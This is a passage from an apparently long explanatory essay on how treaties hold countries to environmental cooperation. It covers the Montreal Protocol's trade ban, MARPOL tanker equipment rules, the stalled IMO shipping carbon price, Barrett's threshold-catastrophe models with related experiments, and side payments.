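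The treaty also restricts trade with countries that have not joined. Members had to stop importing CFCs from these countries in 1990. They later stopped exporting CFCs to them and importing their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country could avoid these restrictions without joining if it showed that it met the treaty's limits.

### Why members were willing to stop trading

Without the ban, factories in non-member countries could have supplied CFCs to members' markets as members cut their own production and the chemicals became scarce. Members would have paid for substitutes and lost business to firms that hadn't, while the imported CFCs continued to destroy the ozone layer. The ban stopped this trade leakage, so members had a reason to enforce it apart from punishment.

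The accounting rules strengthened this reason, because a member that quietly kept trading with non-members would have made its own obligation harder to meet. If a country may consume 100 tonnes, makes 110 and exports 10 to another member, its consumption counts as 100 and it complies. From 1993, exporters could no longer subtract sales to non-members, so if the same country exports the 10 tonnes to a non-member, its consumption counts as 110 and it has to sell 10 tonnes less at home. Imports from a non-member would also have used up the importer's allowance.

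By contrast, leakage discouraged participation in the Kyoto Protocol, which had no trade restriction. Barrett counts worries about leakage among the reasons the United States stayed out.

The parties to the ozone treaty also considered banning products made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as electronic circuits cleaned with CFC solvents. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible, because a customs officer can't tell by looking at a circuit board whether it was cleaned with CFCs. This seriously limits the treaty as a precedent for climate, because nearly every traded product is "made with" fossil fuels in this sense. A climate treaty would need the kind of trade restriction that the ozone negotiators gave up on.

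India's decision to join illustrates how the ban could work. India had planned to expand its production and use of CFCs and at first refused to take part. It joined in 1992, when its potential export market was shrinking and members had promised to help pay for the change, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Because the two incentives began within a few years of each other, it is unclear from India's case which mattered more, or whether either would have been enough alone.

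### What the treaty has achieved

Every country in the UN has ratified the protocol, and the parties have ended about 99 per cent of their use of the chemicals it set out to eliminate. In their 2022 scientific assessment, the World Meteorological Organization and UNEP projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries kept their current policies. Recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades.

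CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases. *The Importance of the Montreal Protocol in Protecting Climate* (Velders et al., 2007) compares actual emissions with a scenario in which they kept growing by a few per cent a year from 1987. By 2010, the difference was roughly five or six times the annual cut that Kyoto required in its first period. The Montreal Protocol, which was written to protect the ozone layer, thus did more for the climate than Kyoto did. The estimate depends on the assumed growth rate, though, and includes cuts that countries might have made without the treaty.

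Compliance has been good but not perfect. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions of this banned chemical had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Researchers traced about half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted. Illegal production continued for several years before anyone published evidence of it, which is the slow detection that Harstad worries about. Researchers eventually found the breach by measuring the atmosphere, which would be much harder with carbon dioxide because so many legal sources emit it.

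### Would countries have cut CFCs anyway?

An official estimate from the time gives the best reason to doubt that the treaty solved a prisoners' dilemma. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the costs and benefits of the first Montreal limits for the United States, mostly counting future deaths from skin cancer:

| Who makes the cuts | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US |
|---|---|---|
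| The United States alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |
| All parties to the treaty | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |

On these figures, the United States would gain 65 times what it spent even if no other country did anything. It had no incentive to free ride, and it had already banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978. It would gain another $2,202 billion if other countries acted, which explains why it pressed so hard for a treaty.

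Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good*, extended the argument to other countries by examining how far they reduced their CFC emissions in the late 1980s, before the treaty required any reductions. The cuts fit their model, in which each country chooses the abatement that suits it and richer countries do more. They concluded that the protocol may largely have written down cuts that governments were already prepared to make. The participation game gives the same result when abatement is very cheap.

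The study's data cannot settle the matter. Some of the cuts came after governments signed the treaty in 1987, and a firm that expects a limit will start to adjust before it applies. More importantly, the data end before the trade ban began in 1990 and before the parties replaced a 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out. The study provides good evidence about rich countries' first steps, but almost none about the later ones or about countries like India.

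A related explanation is that Montreal succeeded because the most important companies expected to gain from it. DuPont, the largest American maker of CFCs, no longer earned large profits from them because its patents had expired, and it had already researched substitutes. It stood to gain if regulation forced customers to switch. The political scientist Jessica Green told Inside Climate News that losers from climate policy, by contrast, "fight like hell" against it.

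Stephen Andersen, who worked on ozone at the Environmental Protection Agency, remembers the order of events differently. He recalls that industry opposed the treaty until governments signed it and was "flabbergasted" when they did. Companies disclosed almost nothing at a meeting on alternatives that he held before the signing, but afterward they found that they could do more than they had expected. DuPont announced in March 1988, six months after the signing, that it would stop making CFCs. That timing fits Andersen's account, but the announcement also came days after a panel of scientists had reported that ozone was already thinning over populated areas. Andersen has spent a career supporting the protocol and may give it too much credit. Still, if a treaty creates the market for substitutes, producers' support is partly a result of the treaty and can't be a complete alternative explanation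 for it.

Wagner's study of ratification dates is a more systematic test. It found that countries hastened one another's ratification, mostly through economic ties, as we would expect if trade created a tipping point. But the average effect was modest, at about seven months, and the study measured when countries ratified, not how much they abated.

The treaty has a procedure for dealing with members that break its limits, but Victor found that the procedure could handle only minor violations. When Russia openly violated the limits in the 1990s, other governments had to improvise enforcement outside the procedure. Russia changed course in response to large payments and threats of trade sanctions.

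The Kigali Amendment's ban on trading HFCs with non-members begins only in 2033, yet more than 160 parties have already ratified the amendment. They may be anticipating the ban, but producers' interests also mattered. Inside Climate News reported that American chemical companies and Republican senators urged the first Trump administration to join, and the United States ratified in 2022.

The evidence suggests that rich countries, above all the United States, would have cut CFCs substantially without the trade ban. The ban and the payments probably explain more about why production didn't move elsewhere and why nearly every other country eventually joined, though nobody has cleanly separated the effects of the two. Barrett calls Montreal an imperfect analogue for climate change, since CFCs had few uses and their makers were well placed to sell the replacements, while oil companies are much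 less well placed to sell replacements for oil.

### Oil tankers: from discharge limits to equipment

Low costs explain less about the tanker rules. An empty tanker needs ballast to stay stable. For most of the twentieth century, crews pumped seawater into the empty cargo tanks and later discharged the oily water into the sea. A 1954 treaty restricted these discharges near coasts, and later amendments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge per mile and per voyage.

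In *Regime Design Matters*, Ronald Mitchell (1994) found that these limits did little. In the mid-1970s, oil companies' own tankers discharged about three times the legal amount. Independent owners had about two-thirds of the fleet, and their tankers discharged about 30 times the legal amount, not much less than if they had made no effort to reduce discharges. The crew of a patrol aircraft might see a slick but could rarely prove which ship had left it or how much oil it contained. If a ship broke the limits on the high seas, only the country where it was registered (its flag state) could prosecute, and many flag states had no interest in doing so.

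In the 1970s governments negotiated a new convention, MARPOL, which added equipment standards. New tankers had to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that it never touched oil, and equipment for washing cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water. Owners of older tankers could choose either system. Mitchell found that 94 per cent of tankers built before 1980 had at least one of the systems by 1991, and 98 per cent of those built after 1982 had both.

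The comparison is unusually informative because the equipment rules and discharge limits applied to the same industry, the same pollution and often the same ships. Cost cannot explain why owners complied more with the equipment rules. They might have adopted crude oil washing anyway, because it saves some cargo that would otherwise go overboard. But they also installed separate ballast tanks, which take up space that could hold oil and bring the owner nothing in return. A discharge limit would have been cheaper for many owners to meet, but they had little reason to comply.

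Mitchell attributes the better compliance to the rule being easier to check and enforce. An inspector can see in any port, at any time, whether a ship has separate ballast tanks. Shipyards, insurers and the societies that certify ships could also check, so an owner would have had trouble ordering a tanker without the tanks. MARPOL also let port authorities detain a ship that lacked the equipment without waiting for its flag state to act, which hurt owners because an idle tanker loses money every day.

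### How port access spread the standard

Ports in MARPOL countries apply the treaty's rules to all visiting ships, so an owner who wants to deliver oil there can't avoid the rules by registering a ship in a country that hasn't joined. Suppose the equipment costs an owner 5 a year, and an unequipped ship loses 1 a year in business for each country that closes its ports to it. The owner will install the equipment once more than five countries require it. In the earlier example of a trade ban among 20 countries, the tipping point was 14 others.

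The threshold is lower because shipowners decide whether to install the equipment, and each ship must meet the requirements of every port on its route. Limiting unequipped tankers to ports that don't require the equipment is unattractive because tankers change routes and owners over a life of 20 years or more, and a ship that cannot enter major ports is worth less. Once most ships have the equipment, flag states lose little by joining.

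It mattered that the United States, a huge oil importer, was willing to act first. In the 1970s it pushed for the equipment rules and threatened to impose its own if the negotiations failed. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, Congress required double hulls for tankers in American waters in 1990, and MARPOL's parties adopted a similar rule in 1992. Oil companies added to the pressure from port inspectors by demanding safer tankers from 1989 on, according to Lister, Taudal Poulsen and Ponte (2015) in *Orchestrating Transnational Environmental Governance in Maritime Shipping*.

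The treaty on ballast water shows that port access does not always speed up a treaty's entry into force. Ships carry organisms from one sea to another in their ballast tanks, and governments adopted a convention in 2004 to stop this. It did not take effect until 2017, because it needed ratification by at least 30 countries with a combined 35 per cent of the world's shipping tonnage. Wan (2016), in *Four routes to better maritime governance*, notes that countries with tiny fleets, such as the Maldives, joined early, but Panama, which had more than 18 per cent of world tonnage on its register, waited until 2016 after strong industry lobbying. A threshold of 30 per cent would have brought the treaty into force in 2013.

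A minimum participation clause of this kind lets the flag states of polluting ships control when the rules take effect, although the harm falls on coastal states. Meanwhile, the United States set its own approval process for treatment equipment. By May 2016 it had approved none of the 65 designs approved by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. An owner who bought early could end up with a million-dollar system that the most important port state rejected. Unless different ports require compatible equipment, making port access depend on equipment makes early investment riskier.

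### A global carbon price for ships

The IMO's proposed Net-Zero Framework should in theory benefit from the same mechanism as the tanker rules. It would amend MARPOL's rules on air pollution, which already bind 108 parties with 97 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage, according to IMO (2025). It would apply to ships over 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce 85 per cent of international shipping's carbon dioxide emissions, and ports could enforce it against ships from countries that opposed it.

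The framework sets two annual targets for the greenhouse gases a ship emits per unit of energy, counting emissions from making the fuel as well as burning it. A ship pays one price for emissions between the two targets and a higher price for emissions above the looser one. The draft set these prices at $100 and $380 a tonne for 2028 to 2030. A ship with 400 tonnes of emissions between the two targets and 100 tonnes above the looser one would owe $78,000. Ships that beat the stricter target earn credits, which they can sell to ships that exceed the looser one. The payments go into a fund that rewards very clean ships and helps poorer countries.

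Compliance would be harder to check than on tankers. An inspector can see a ballast tank but cannot tell from a sample of methanol or ammonia whether the producer made it with renewable electricity or natural gas. IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee "back on track" towards consensus* (2026) describes a planned expert workshop on tracking fuel along its supply chain. The fund also made the framework more contentious than a rule that only covered equipment, because governments had to agree on who would control the money.

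In April 2025, American diplomats walked out of the talks and threatened "reciprocal measures" against countries that supported the Net-Zero Framework. Sixty-three delegations approved the draft anyway (Zaritsky and Patrick, *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?*, 2026). Before the final adoption vote planned for October, the US government threatened supporters with visa restrictions, commercial penalties, a ban on their ships in American ports and sanctions on officials, according to TerraDaily. On 17 October, countries voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year, reportedly on a Saudi motion (*Discussions on adoption of Net-Zero Framework adjourned to 2026*, 2025).

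At a working group in late November 2026, most of the governments that spoke still backed the framework's original design (Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text*, 2026). But Laura DiBella, who chairs the US Federal Maritime Commission, had told an industry meeting that month that it "cannot be adopted, will never be enforced". She also said she had warned major flag states of consequences worth "billions of dollars" if they supported it (MarineLink's *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal*, 2026). Large flag states joined the opposition (The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027*, 2026).

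The committee met from 30 November but did not hold the 4 December session at which it could have adopted the framework. Governments agreed instead on a three-page outline for a new text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the outline replaces the two targets with a single one that splits in two at an unspecified later date. Companies that miss their targets could also invest in clean shipping projects, and earn a return, instead of paying into the fund. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, with the first year of compliance in 2030. Negotiations continue in April 2027.

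### When a powerful country opposes the treaty

The American threats worked like a trade ban in reverse, by attaching a loss to joining. The 20-country example with a trade ban shows how strong the effect can be. A country gains 2k − 28 by joining if k others have joined. Now suppose that one powerful country will never join and imposes a penalty on each country that does:

| Penalty on each member | Other members needed before joining pays |
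|---|---|
| 0 | 14 |
| 4 | 16 |
| 8 | 18 |
| More than 8 | Impossible |

If the opponent stays outside, at most 18 others can join any given country, so a penalty above 8 eliminates the cooperative equilibrium. A smaller penalty leaves it in place but makes it harder to reach.

A threat against everyone may not be credible. The United States could hardly bar the ships of every country that supported the framework, because foreign ships carry most of its seaborne trade. Suppose the opponent can inflict a total loss of only 60, spread evenly among the members. Five members would lose 12 each, but 19 members would lose only about 3 each, less than the 8 that each gains by joining when all the others do. The 19 could defy the opponent if they acted together. But each needs to be confident that at least 16 others will hold firm, and a country that expects the rest to give in is better off giving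 in first.

The United States could also carry out some of its threats, such as refusing visas to another country's officials, with almost no harm to itself, whereas a treaty's members often hurt themselves when they punish a free rider. Nor did the United States have to change every government's mind. Under MARPOL, adopting an amendment takes two-thirds of the parties that vote, but a simple majority was enough to adjourn.

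The threats may not have decided the outcome. Saudi Arabia and other oil producers had their own reasons to oppose a carbon price, and some flag states and shipowners worried about the cost and supply of clean fuels. Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, blamed changes of government, shifting priorities and unexpected conflicts. He also said that forcing a vote could have made later work on the rules harder. The votes in April and October 2025 were on different questions, so the fall from 63 supporters to 49 opponents of delay does not measure how many countries the United States intimidated. Still, the timing and DiBella's own account suggest that the pressure mattered.

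The direct costs to Americans were also small, at about $15 per person a year by 2030 according to Zaritsky and Patrick. They attribute the opposition mainly to the idea of a tax that the US Treasury would neither collect nor spend. The United States also wanted the rules to favour liquefied natural gas, of which it is the largest exporter. It would have paid little under the treaty, but it worked to stop other countries from going ahead instead of free riding on them. Most of the models leave out this case.

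The United States had the largest market, wanted both the tanker and ozone treaties, and used access to its market to spread them. The treaties' design gave it a way to apply pressure, but it is hard to know how well the same design would have worked if the United States had opposed them. We also don't know whether the shipping framework's carbon price would spread through ports once in force, because the United States intervened before the framework could start.

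Supporters could still try a smaller version. The EU has charged ships for carbon emissions since 2024, including half of the emissions on voyages between its ports and the rest of the world. Shipowners dislike facing different charges in different places, and the International Chamber of Shipping wants a global rule to replace them. If more countries introduced compatible charges, ships would have to pay them to reach those ports, even if their flag states objected. But carbon charges do not spread quite as ballast tanks did, because a tanker carries its equipment to every port, while a ship can burn clean fuel on routes with carbon charges and cheaper oil on the rest.

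## Can fear of a catastrophe hold an agreement together?

A trade ban or an equipment standard creates a tipping point only if negotiators design it well and no powerful country blocks it. The threat of a catastrophe might change countries' incentives without any design. Governments have come to describe climate change as this kind of threat, and the accord they reached at Copenhagen in 2009 named 2°C of warming as a limit they should not cross. In his 2013 paper, Barrett asks whether the fear of crossing such a limit could make a climate treaty self-enforcing.

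He adds one term to the usual model. Each country still receives bQ − cq²/2, but if total abatement Q falls below a catastrophic threshold Q̄, every country also loses X. The other benefits of abatement grow with each unit, but countries suffer the full loss X even if they miss the threshold by a single unit. X covers all the damage from the catastrophe, including harm in the distant future, such as centuries of rising seas from a melting ice sheet. The same model could describe a fish stock that dies out below a certain size.

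### When avoiding the catastrophe pays, and for whom

Barrett's example has 20 countries, b = c = 1, and a threshold of 600. Without the threat of catastrophe, the countries' best total would be 400.

If the countries share the work of reaching 600 equally, each abates 30 and gets 600 − 450 = 150. If they cooperate perfectly but let the catastrophe happen, each abates 20 and gets 200 − X. Avoiding it is therefore worthwhile for all of them together if X is at least 50. In general, the condition is

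X ≥ b²N²/2c − bQ̄ + cQ̄²/2N²

A single country makes a different comparison. Suppose the other 19 abate 30 each. If this country does the same, it gets 150. If it drops to 1, the total is only 571, the catastrophe happens, and the country gets 570.5 − X. It will do its share only if X is at least 420.5, or in general if

X ≥ (c/2)(Q̄/N − b/c)²

When this second condition holds, avoiding the catastrophe is a Nash equilibrium. The table gives one country's payoff for three sizes of loss:

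| Loss (X) | All abate 30 | This country abates 1, the others 30 | All abate 20 | All abate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 150 | 540.5 | 170 | −10.5 |
| 300 | 150 | 270.5 | −100 | −280.5 |
| 500 | 150 | 70.5 | −300 | −480.5 |

A catastrophe that would cause a loss of 30 is not worth preventing. If the loss would be 300, all the countries would gain by preventing it, but each does better by letting the others abate, so they face a prisoners' dilemma. If the loss would be 500, a country that expects the others to abate 30 wants to do the same.

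Even then, the countries can fail to prevent the catastrophe. If every other country abates 1, the remaining country would have to abate 581 to reach the threshold, at a cost of almost 169,000. So there is a second equilibrium in which every country abates 1 and the catastrophe happens. But the countries are now in a coordination game, and a treaty can help them settle on the better equilibrium.

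The limits of 50 and 420.5 differ because abatement also reduces gradual damage. If its only benefit were preventing the catastrophe, both limits would be 450. Counting the reduction in gradual damage to all 20 countries lowers the first limit to 50, but a single country counts only the reduction in its own damage, which lowers the second limit only to 420.5.

### Why a treaty fails between the two limits

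When X is between 50 and 420.5, a treaty might still hold if the other members responded harshly enough when one left. Barrett assumes that treaty members choose their abatement first and outsiders then respond.

If X = 300 and one country leaves, the other 19 know that it will abate up to about 25.5 to avoid the catastrophe. They therefore abate the other 574.5 needed to reach the threshold. Each of them gets a payoff of about 143, while the country that left gets 275, up from 150 as a member. The 19 could punish it by giving up on the threshold, but each of them would then get −118.5, so they don't. Every country would therefore like to be the one that leaves.

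If the other countries threatened to give up on the threshold, this would deter a country from leaving only if the loss X were at least 211.5. But they would carry out the threat only if X were below about 60, because a larger loss would hurt them too much. No value of X meets both conditions, so cooperation to avoid the catastrophe fails. Three countries could still sign the usual small treaty, but this would raise total abatement to only 26, and avoiding the catastrophe requires 600.

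A much higher threshold costs more to reach, which makes the threat to give up easier to believe, but this hardly helps. With a threshold of 4,000, avoidance is worthwhile once X reaches 16,200 and is a Nash equilibrium once X reaches 19,800.5. Between those two values, a treaty works only if X is between 16,361.5 and 16,371.5.

Once X exceeds the second limit, a country no longer gains by leaving. If X = 500 and one country leaves the treaty, the others can abate slightly less, so that the country that left abates 32.6 instead of the 30 it would have abated as a member. All 20 countries therefore stay. This result depends on the members being able to commit to their abatement first.

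### Not knowing how bad it would be

Countries will never know the loss X exactly, but in this model that matters little. Countries that care only about average outcomes can use the expected loss instead. If the loss is equally likely to be 0 or 1,000, the expected loss is 500, which is above 420.5, so they can still coordinate. If countries dislike risk, the chance of a very large loss gives them an even stronger reason to avoid the catastrophe.

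Barrett's example is the Millennium Bug. People knew when old computer systems might fail, but not how much damage would follow. The disaster never came, and it is impossible to tell whether the preparations prevented it or the fears were exaggerated.

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that if the probability of a disaster falls too slowly as its size increases, the expected gain from cutting emissions could be infinite. Barrett replies that each country should then want to do everything possible on its own, so a treaty would be unnecessary. He rules out Weitzman's result by assuming that countries are not extremely averse to risk.

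### Not knowing where the threshold is

Now suppose the countries know X but not the exact threshold, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between Qmin and Qmax. To be safe, they have to abate Qmax in total. If one country then falls one unit short, the probability of catastrophe rises by only 1/(Qmax − Qmin), whereas with a known threshold the catastrophe would be certain.

The last unit of a country's share costs cQmax/N. It brings the country b in ordinary benefits and X/(Qmax − Qmin) in reduced risk. The country will therefore do its full share only if

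X ≥ (Qmax − Qmin)(cQmax/N − b)

The running example shows how quickly this requirement rises as the range widens:

| Where the threshold may lie | Loss at which all together should remove the risk | Loss at which each country will do its share |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 600 | 50 | 420.5 |
| 590 to 610 | 55 | 590 |
| 550 to 650 | 78 | 3,150 |
| 500 to 700 | 150 | 6,800 |

If the range is narrower than about 15 units, a country's most tempting alternative is still to drop all the way to 1, and the requirement stays close to 420.5. Barrett's 2013 table gives much higher figures in the last column, such as 8,703 for the range from 590 to 610, but these do not match a country's best choice in his model. Correcting them does not change his conclusion that uncertainty greatly changes what each country is willing to do while hardly changing what the countries should do together.

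In an example with 20 countries, a catastrophe would cost each country 1,000, and preventing it takes total abatement of somewhere between 550 and 650 units. If each country abates 32.5 units, they are safe and each gets about 122. But a country that abates one unit less saves about 32 in abatement costs. It loses only 1 in ordinary benefits and 10 from a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of catastrophe, so every country cuts back. In the only equilibrium where all abate the same amount, each abates 1 unit and the catastrophe is certain, leaving each with −980.5. If the countries knew that the threshold was exactly 600, the same loss would easily be enough to keep them cooperating.

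A range with definite limits is a favourable case, because the countries at least know a level of abatement that makes them safe. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, there is no such level to agree on. Coordination can still reduce the risk if the loss is huge, the uncertainty is small and there are few countries, but Barrett sees little reason to expect these conditions for climate change. Whether the curve has thin or fat tails makes little difference to his result.

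There is large uncertainty about where the actual threshold lies. Barrett cites research by Johan Rockström and colleagues, who concluded from past climates that the polar ice sheets have a critical threshold between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air. The concentration has already passed 350.

### Experiments with a known threshold

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues turned the problem into a game, which Barrett describes. Six players each received €40 and, in each of ten rounds, could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If not, each had a 90 per cent chance of losing it. Each player would keep €20 if everyone contributed €2 per round, but only €4 on average if nobody contributed. Yet only five of the ten groups reached the target.

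Barrett attributes the failures to the ban on communication. He calculates that a treaty would easily solve this game. If one player refused to join, the other five could contribute a total of €84 and leave the sixth to contribute the remaining €36. That player would then keep only €4, and so would have preferred to join.

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) tested the effect of communication in an experiment with 240 students in Magdeburg. They lowered the chance of loss to 50 per cent, which made cooperation less rewarding. A computer played the first three rounds. In half of the groups, it took €2 per round from every player. In the other half, it took €4 per round from three players and nothing from the other three, so when players began choosing their own contributions, the richer ones had €40 and the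 poorer ones €28. In some groups, players could also make two non-binding announcements of how much they planned to contribute.

| Starting position | Groups reaching the target without pledges | Groups reaching it with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With only ten groups of each kind, chance could explain part of these differences. But on average the players also kept closely to their second pledges, as we would expect in a coordination game.

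In the unequal groups, success depended on whether the rich players made up for their head start. In successful groups, they gave an average of €3.17 in the first free round, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed. By the end, rich and poor players in successful groups had each contributed about €20. In failing groups, the rich had given €12.83 and the poor €18.17. Among the poor players, 90 per cent thought the rich should contribute more in the free rounds, but only 62 per cent of the rich agreed. Players who all want to avoid disaster can therefore still disagree about who should pay, and their group can fail while they wait for one another to accept a fair share.

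*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also finds that communication helps, even in culturally mixed groups. Communication had no effect on committed free riders, but it helped cooperative players keep contributing after their group had fallen behind.

### How narrow does the uncertainty have to be?

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested both kinds of uncertainty in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. Uncertainty about the size of the loss had no effect on whether players cooperated, but uncertainty about the threshold made cooperation collapse. Their later paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), examined how much uncertainty about the threshold it takes for cooperation to collapse.

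Five hundred students played in groups of ten. Each could contribute up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and each contributed chip gave every member €0.05. If the group's total fell below a threshold, each member lost €15. The threshold was either exactly 150 chips or a random number from a range centred on 150. Players first proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, then chose their actual contributions once.

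The theory predicts how wide the range can be before cooperation breaks down. An expensive chip costs a player €0.95 after deducting the €0.05 it earns. If the range is r chips wide, holding back one chip adds 15/r euros to the player's expected loss. So a player wants to contribute only if 15/r is at least 0.95, or r is at most 15.8. A range from 145 to 155 is narrow enough, but one from 140 to 160 is too wide.

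| Threshold | Chips needed for safety | Average contributed | Groups that removed the risk | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 155 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 160 | 117.4 | none | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 165 | 112.9 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 200 | 77.2 | none | 18% |

When the range was 145 to 155, the six groups that did not remove the risk still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping the loss. With a slightly wider range of 140 to 160, every group was certain to suffer it. The theory correctly predicted where cooperation would fail, but it also predicted that players would then contribute nothing. Instead, groups gave between 77 and 117 chips, many of them cheap ones.

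Players who faced more uncertainty proposed higher targets but contributed less. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment on pledge and review, players also knew only a range for the threshold, according to Inside Climate News. The experiment therefore tested publicity where players have the most reason to break their promises.

In another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, players still cooperated more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced only gradual damage (cited in Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*). Fear of a catastrophe may therefore increase abatement, but not enough to prevent the catastrophe.

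### Could early warnings restore cooperation?

Scientists may be able to locate a threshold more precisely as the world approaches it. For example, some natural systems recover more slowly from small disturbances when they are near an abrupt change. If such a signal narrowed the uncertainty enough, it could turn a prisoners' dilemma back into a coordination game.

Hurlstone, White and Newell tested the effect of a warning that arrives halfway through the game. Each player in a group of six had $40 to contribute over ten rounds, and if the group's total contributions fell short of a threshold, it lost 90 per cent of its remaining money. Some groups knew throughout that the threshold was $120. The others knew at first only that it lay between $0 and $240, and some of these unexpectedly received a narrower range for the threshold before the sixth round.

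| What the group knew by the end | Average contributed | Average chance of avoiding the loss | Groups contributing at least $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% | 90% |
| $0 to $240 | $101 | 42% | 30% |
| $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% | 40% |
| $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% | 70% |

The wide warning had little effect. Groups that received the narrow warning contributed significantly more than groups that received none, but the improvement in their chance of avoiding the loss was not statistically significant. Comparing those chances probably understates the warning's effect, because a warning also rules out the low thresholds that modest contributions could have met. A total of $101 gives a 42 per cent chance of avoiding the loss under the original range, 24 per cent under the wide warning and none under the narrow one.

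Even when the warning gave a narrow range, only two of the ten groups reached the $132 that would have made them safe. The average group fell short by less than $2 per player. Most groups seem to have aimed for the middle of the range, which left about an even chance of disaster.

A warning about the climate may also come too late, because, as Barrett points out, these signals appear only near a threshold, when countries would have to cut emissions quickly and at great expense. The signals can miss a real threshold or indicate one that doesn't exist. Hurlstone and colleagues did not test a warning that the threshold was closer than players had thought. Such a warning might spur governments to act or persuade them that it was too late.

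### From students to states

The experiments are good evidence that uncertainty about a threshold can prevent cooperation among people who would otherwise cooperate, but much weaker evidence about how precisely scientists need to locate a climate threshold. In the poker-chip game, the dividing line was 15.8 chips because the loss was €15. If the loss had been €150, the dividing line would have been 158 chips, and the theory would have allowed cooperation even if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. For the climate, the precision needed depends on how large the damage would be compared with the cost of the last cuts, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

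The rules of the game also affect the results. In Barrett and Dannenberg's single-decision game, groups had almost no chance of avoiding the loss under the widest range, whereas groups in the ten-round game had a 42 per cent chance under an even wider one. Repetition may have helped, since players could see whether the others were contributing. But the range in the ten-round game started at zero, so every dollar reduced the risk, while the first 100 chips in the single-decision game did not. Governments also negotiate repeatedly, which is a reason for some optimism, but they cannot be sure that their next cuts will reduce the risk at all.

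Laboratory players also lose their money within the hour and under the same rule. The damage from a melting ice sheet would unfold over centuries and hit some countries much harder than others. A government that gives little weight to future generations, or expects its own country to escape the worst, has a smaller X than the world as a whole. Tavoni and colleagues add that gradual warming can give early notice of danger but also makes free riding worse, and they advise caution in applying their results to climate policy.

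Governments also act on behalf of other people. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) had representatives play for their groups and let the groups vote them out after each game. People chose representatives who used extortion to make others cooperate. An election may therefore select leaders who try to make other countries pay for avoiding disaster. In the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?*, Milinski maintains that the game captures the basic interaction at climate summits correctly, even though real negotiations are far more complex.

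A political target such as the 2°C limit is difficult to use as a threshold. It could deter free riding if governments believed that crossing it would immediately bring disaster. But within a year of Copenhagen they were discussing 1.5°C instead, and the Paris Agreement mentions both. Exceeding either limit by a tenth of a degree would not obviously trigger a particular loss, so a government has little reason to think that its own cuts will decide the outcome. Barrett advises relying on the design of the treaty rather than on fear of a threshold.

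## Can payments and cheaper technology change what countries want to do?

Negotiators who cannot rely on fear of a catastrophe can try to lower the cost of joining a treaty. Countries that gain a lot from the treaty can make side payments to those that would lose, or governments can make clean technology so cheap that countries adopt it for their own benefit.

Side payments matter because an agreement can leave some members worse off even when it brings large gains overall. *Cooperative agreement between countries of the North Atlantic Ocean reduces marine plastic* (Beaumont, Börger and colleagues, 2025) models the plastic that rivers carry into the ocean, and estimates that full cooperation among 16 countries would cut this pollution by 64 per cent and bring them a combined gain of about $36 billion a year. The United States and Germany would get especially large shares, but the Dominican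 Republic and the Netherlands would lose. Mexico would have to abate more than three times as much as Canada, despite its higher costs, because so much of its plastic drifts into American waters.

### Why identical countries cannot buy cooperation

Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge (2008) prove in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?* that the condition used in the satellite example is enough. If a treaty's members together get more than the total of what each would get if it alone left, the money can be divided so that every member is willing to stay.

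Identical countries cannot meet this condition in a treaty with more than three members. In the running example, each member of a four-country treaty would gain 1.5 by leaving. All four would need compensation to stay, so nobody is left to pay it.

Paying a fourth country to join works only if the original three members have promised to stay whatever happens. A fourth member would raise each of their payoffs from 21.5 to 24, and the newcomer needs only 1.5 to prefer joining, so each could pay 0.5 and still gain. But each would then have 23.5, and any one of them could get 25.5 by leaving. Even with the promise, the three could pay for at most four recruits, and with seven members total abatement would be 62 out of a possible 400. *Modesty pays* (Finus 2004) objects that assuming such a promise almost assumes the result, and doesn't fit the idea of a self-enforcing treaty.

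### When one country gains much more than the others

Payments can do more when countries differ in how much they benefit from abatement. Suppose one of the 20 countries gains more than 1 from each unit of abatement, while the other 19 still gain 1. Applying the same condition gives the largest treaty that this country can hold together:

| Its benefit per unit | Members, including itself | Total abatement | Joint optimum |
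|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 26 | 400 |
| 5 | 4 | 48 | 480 |
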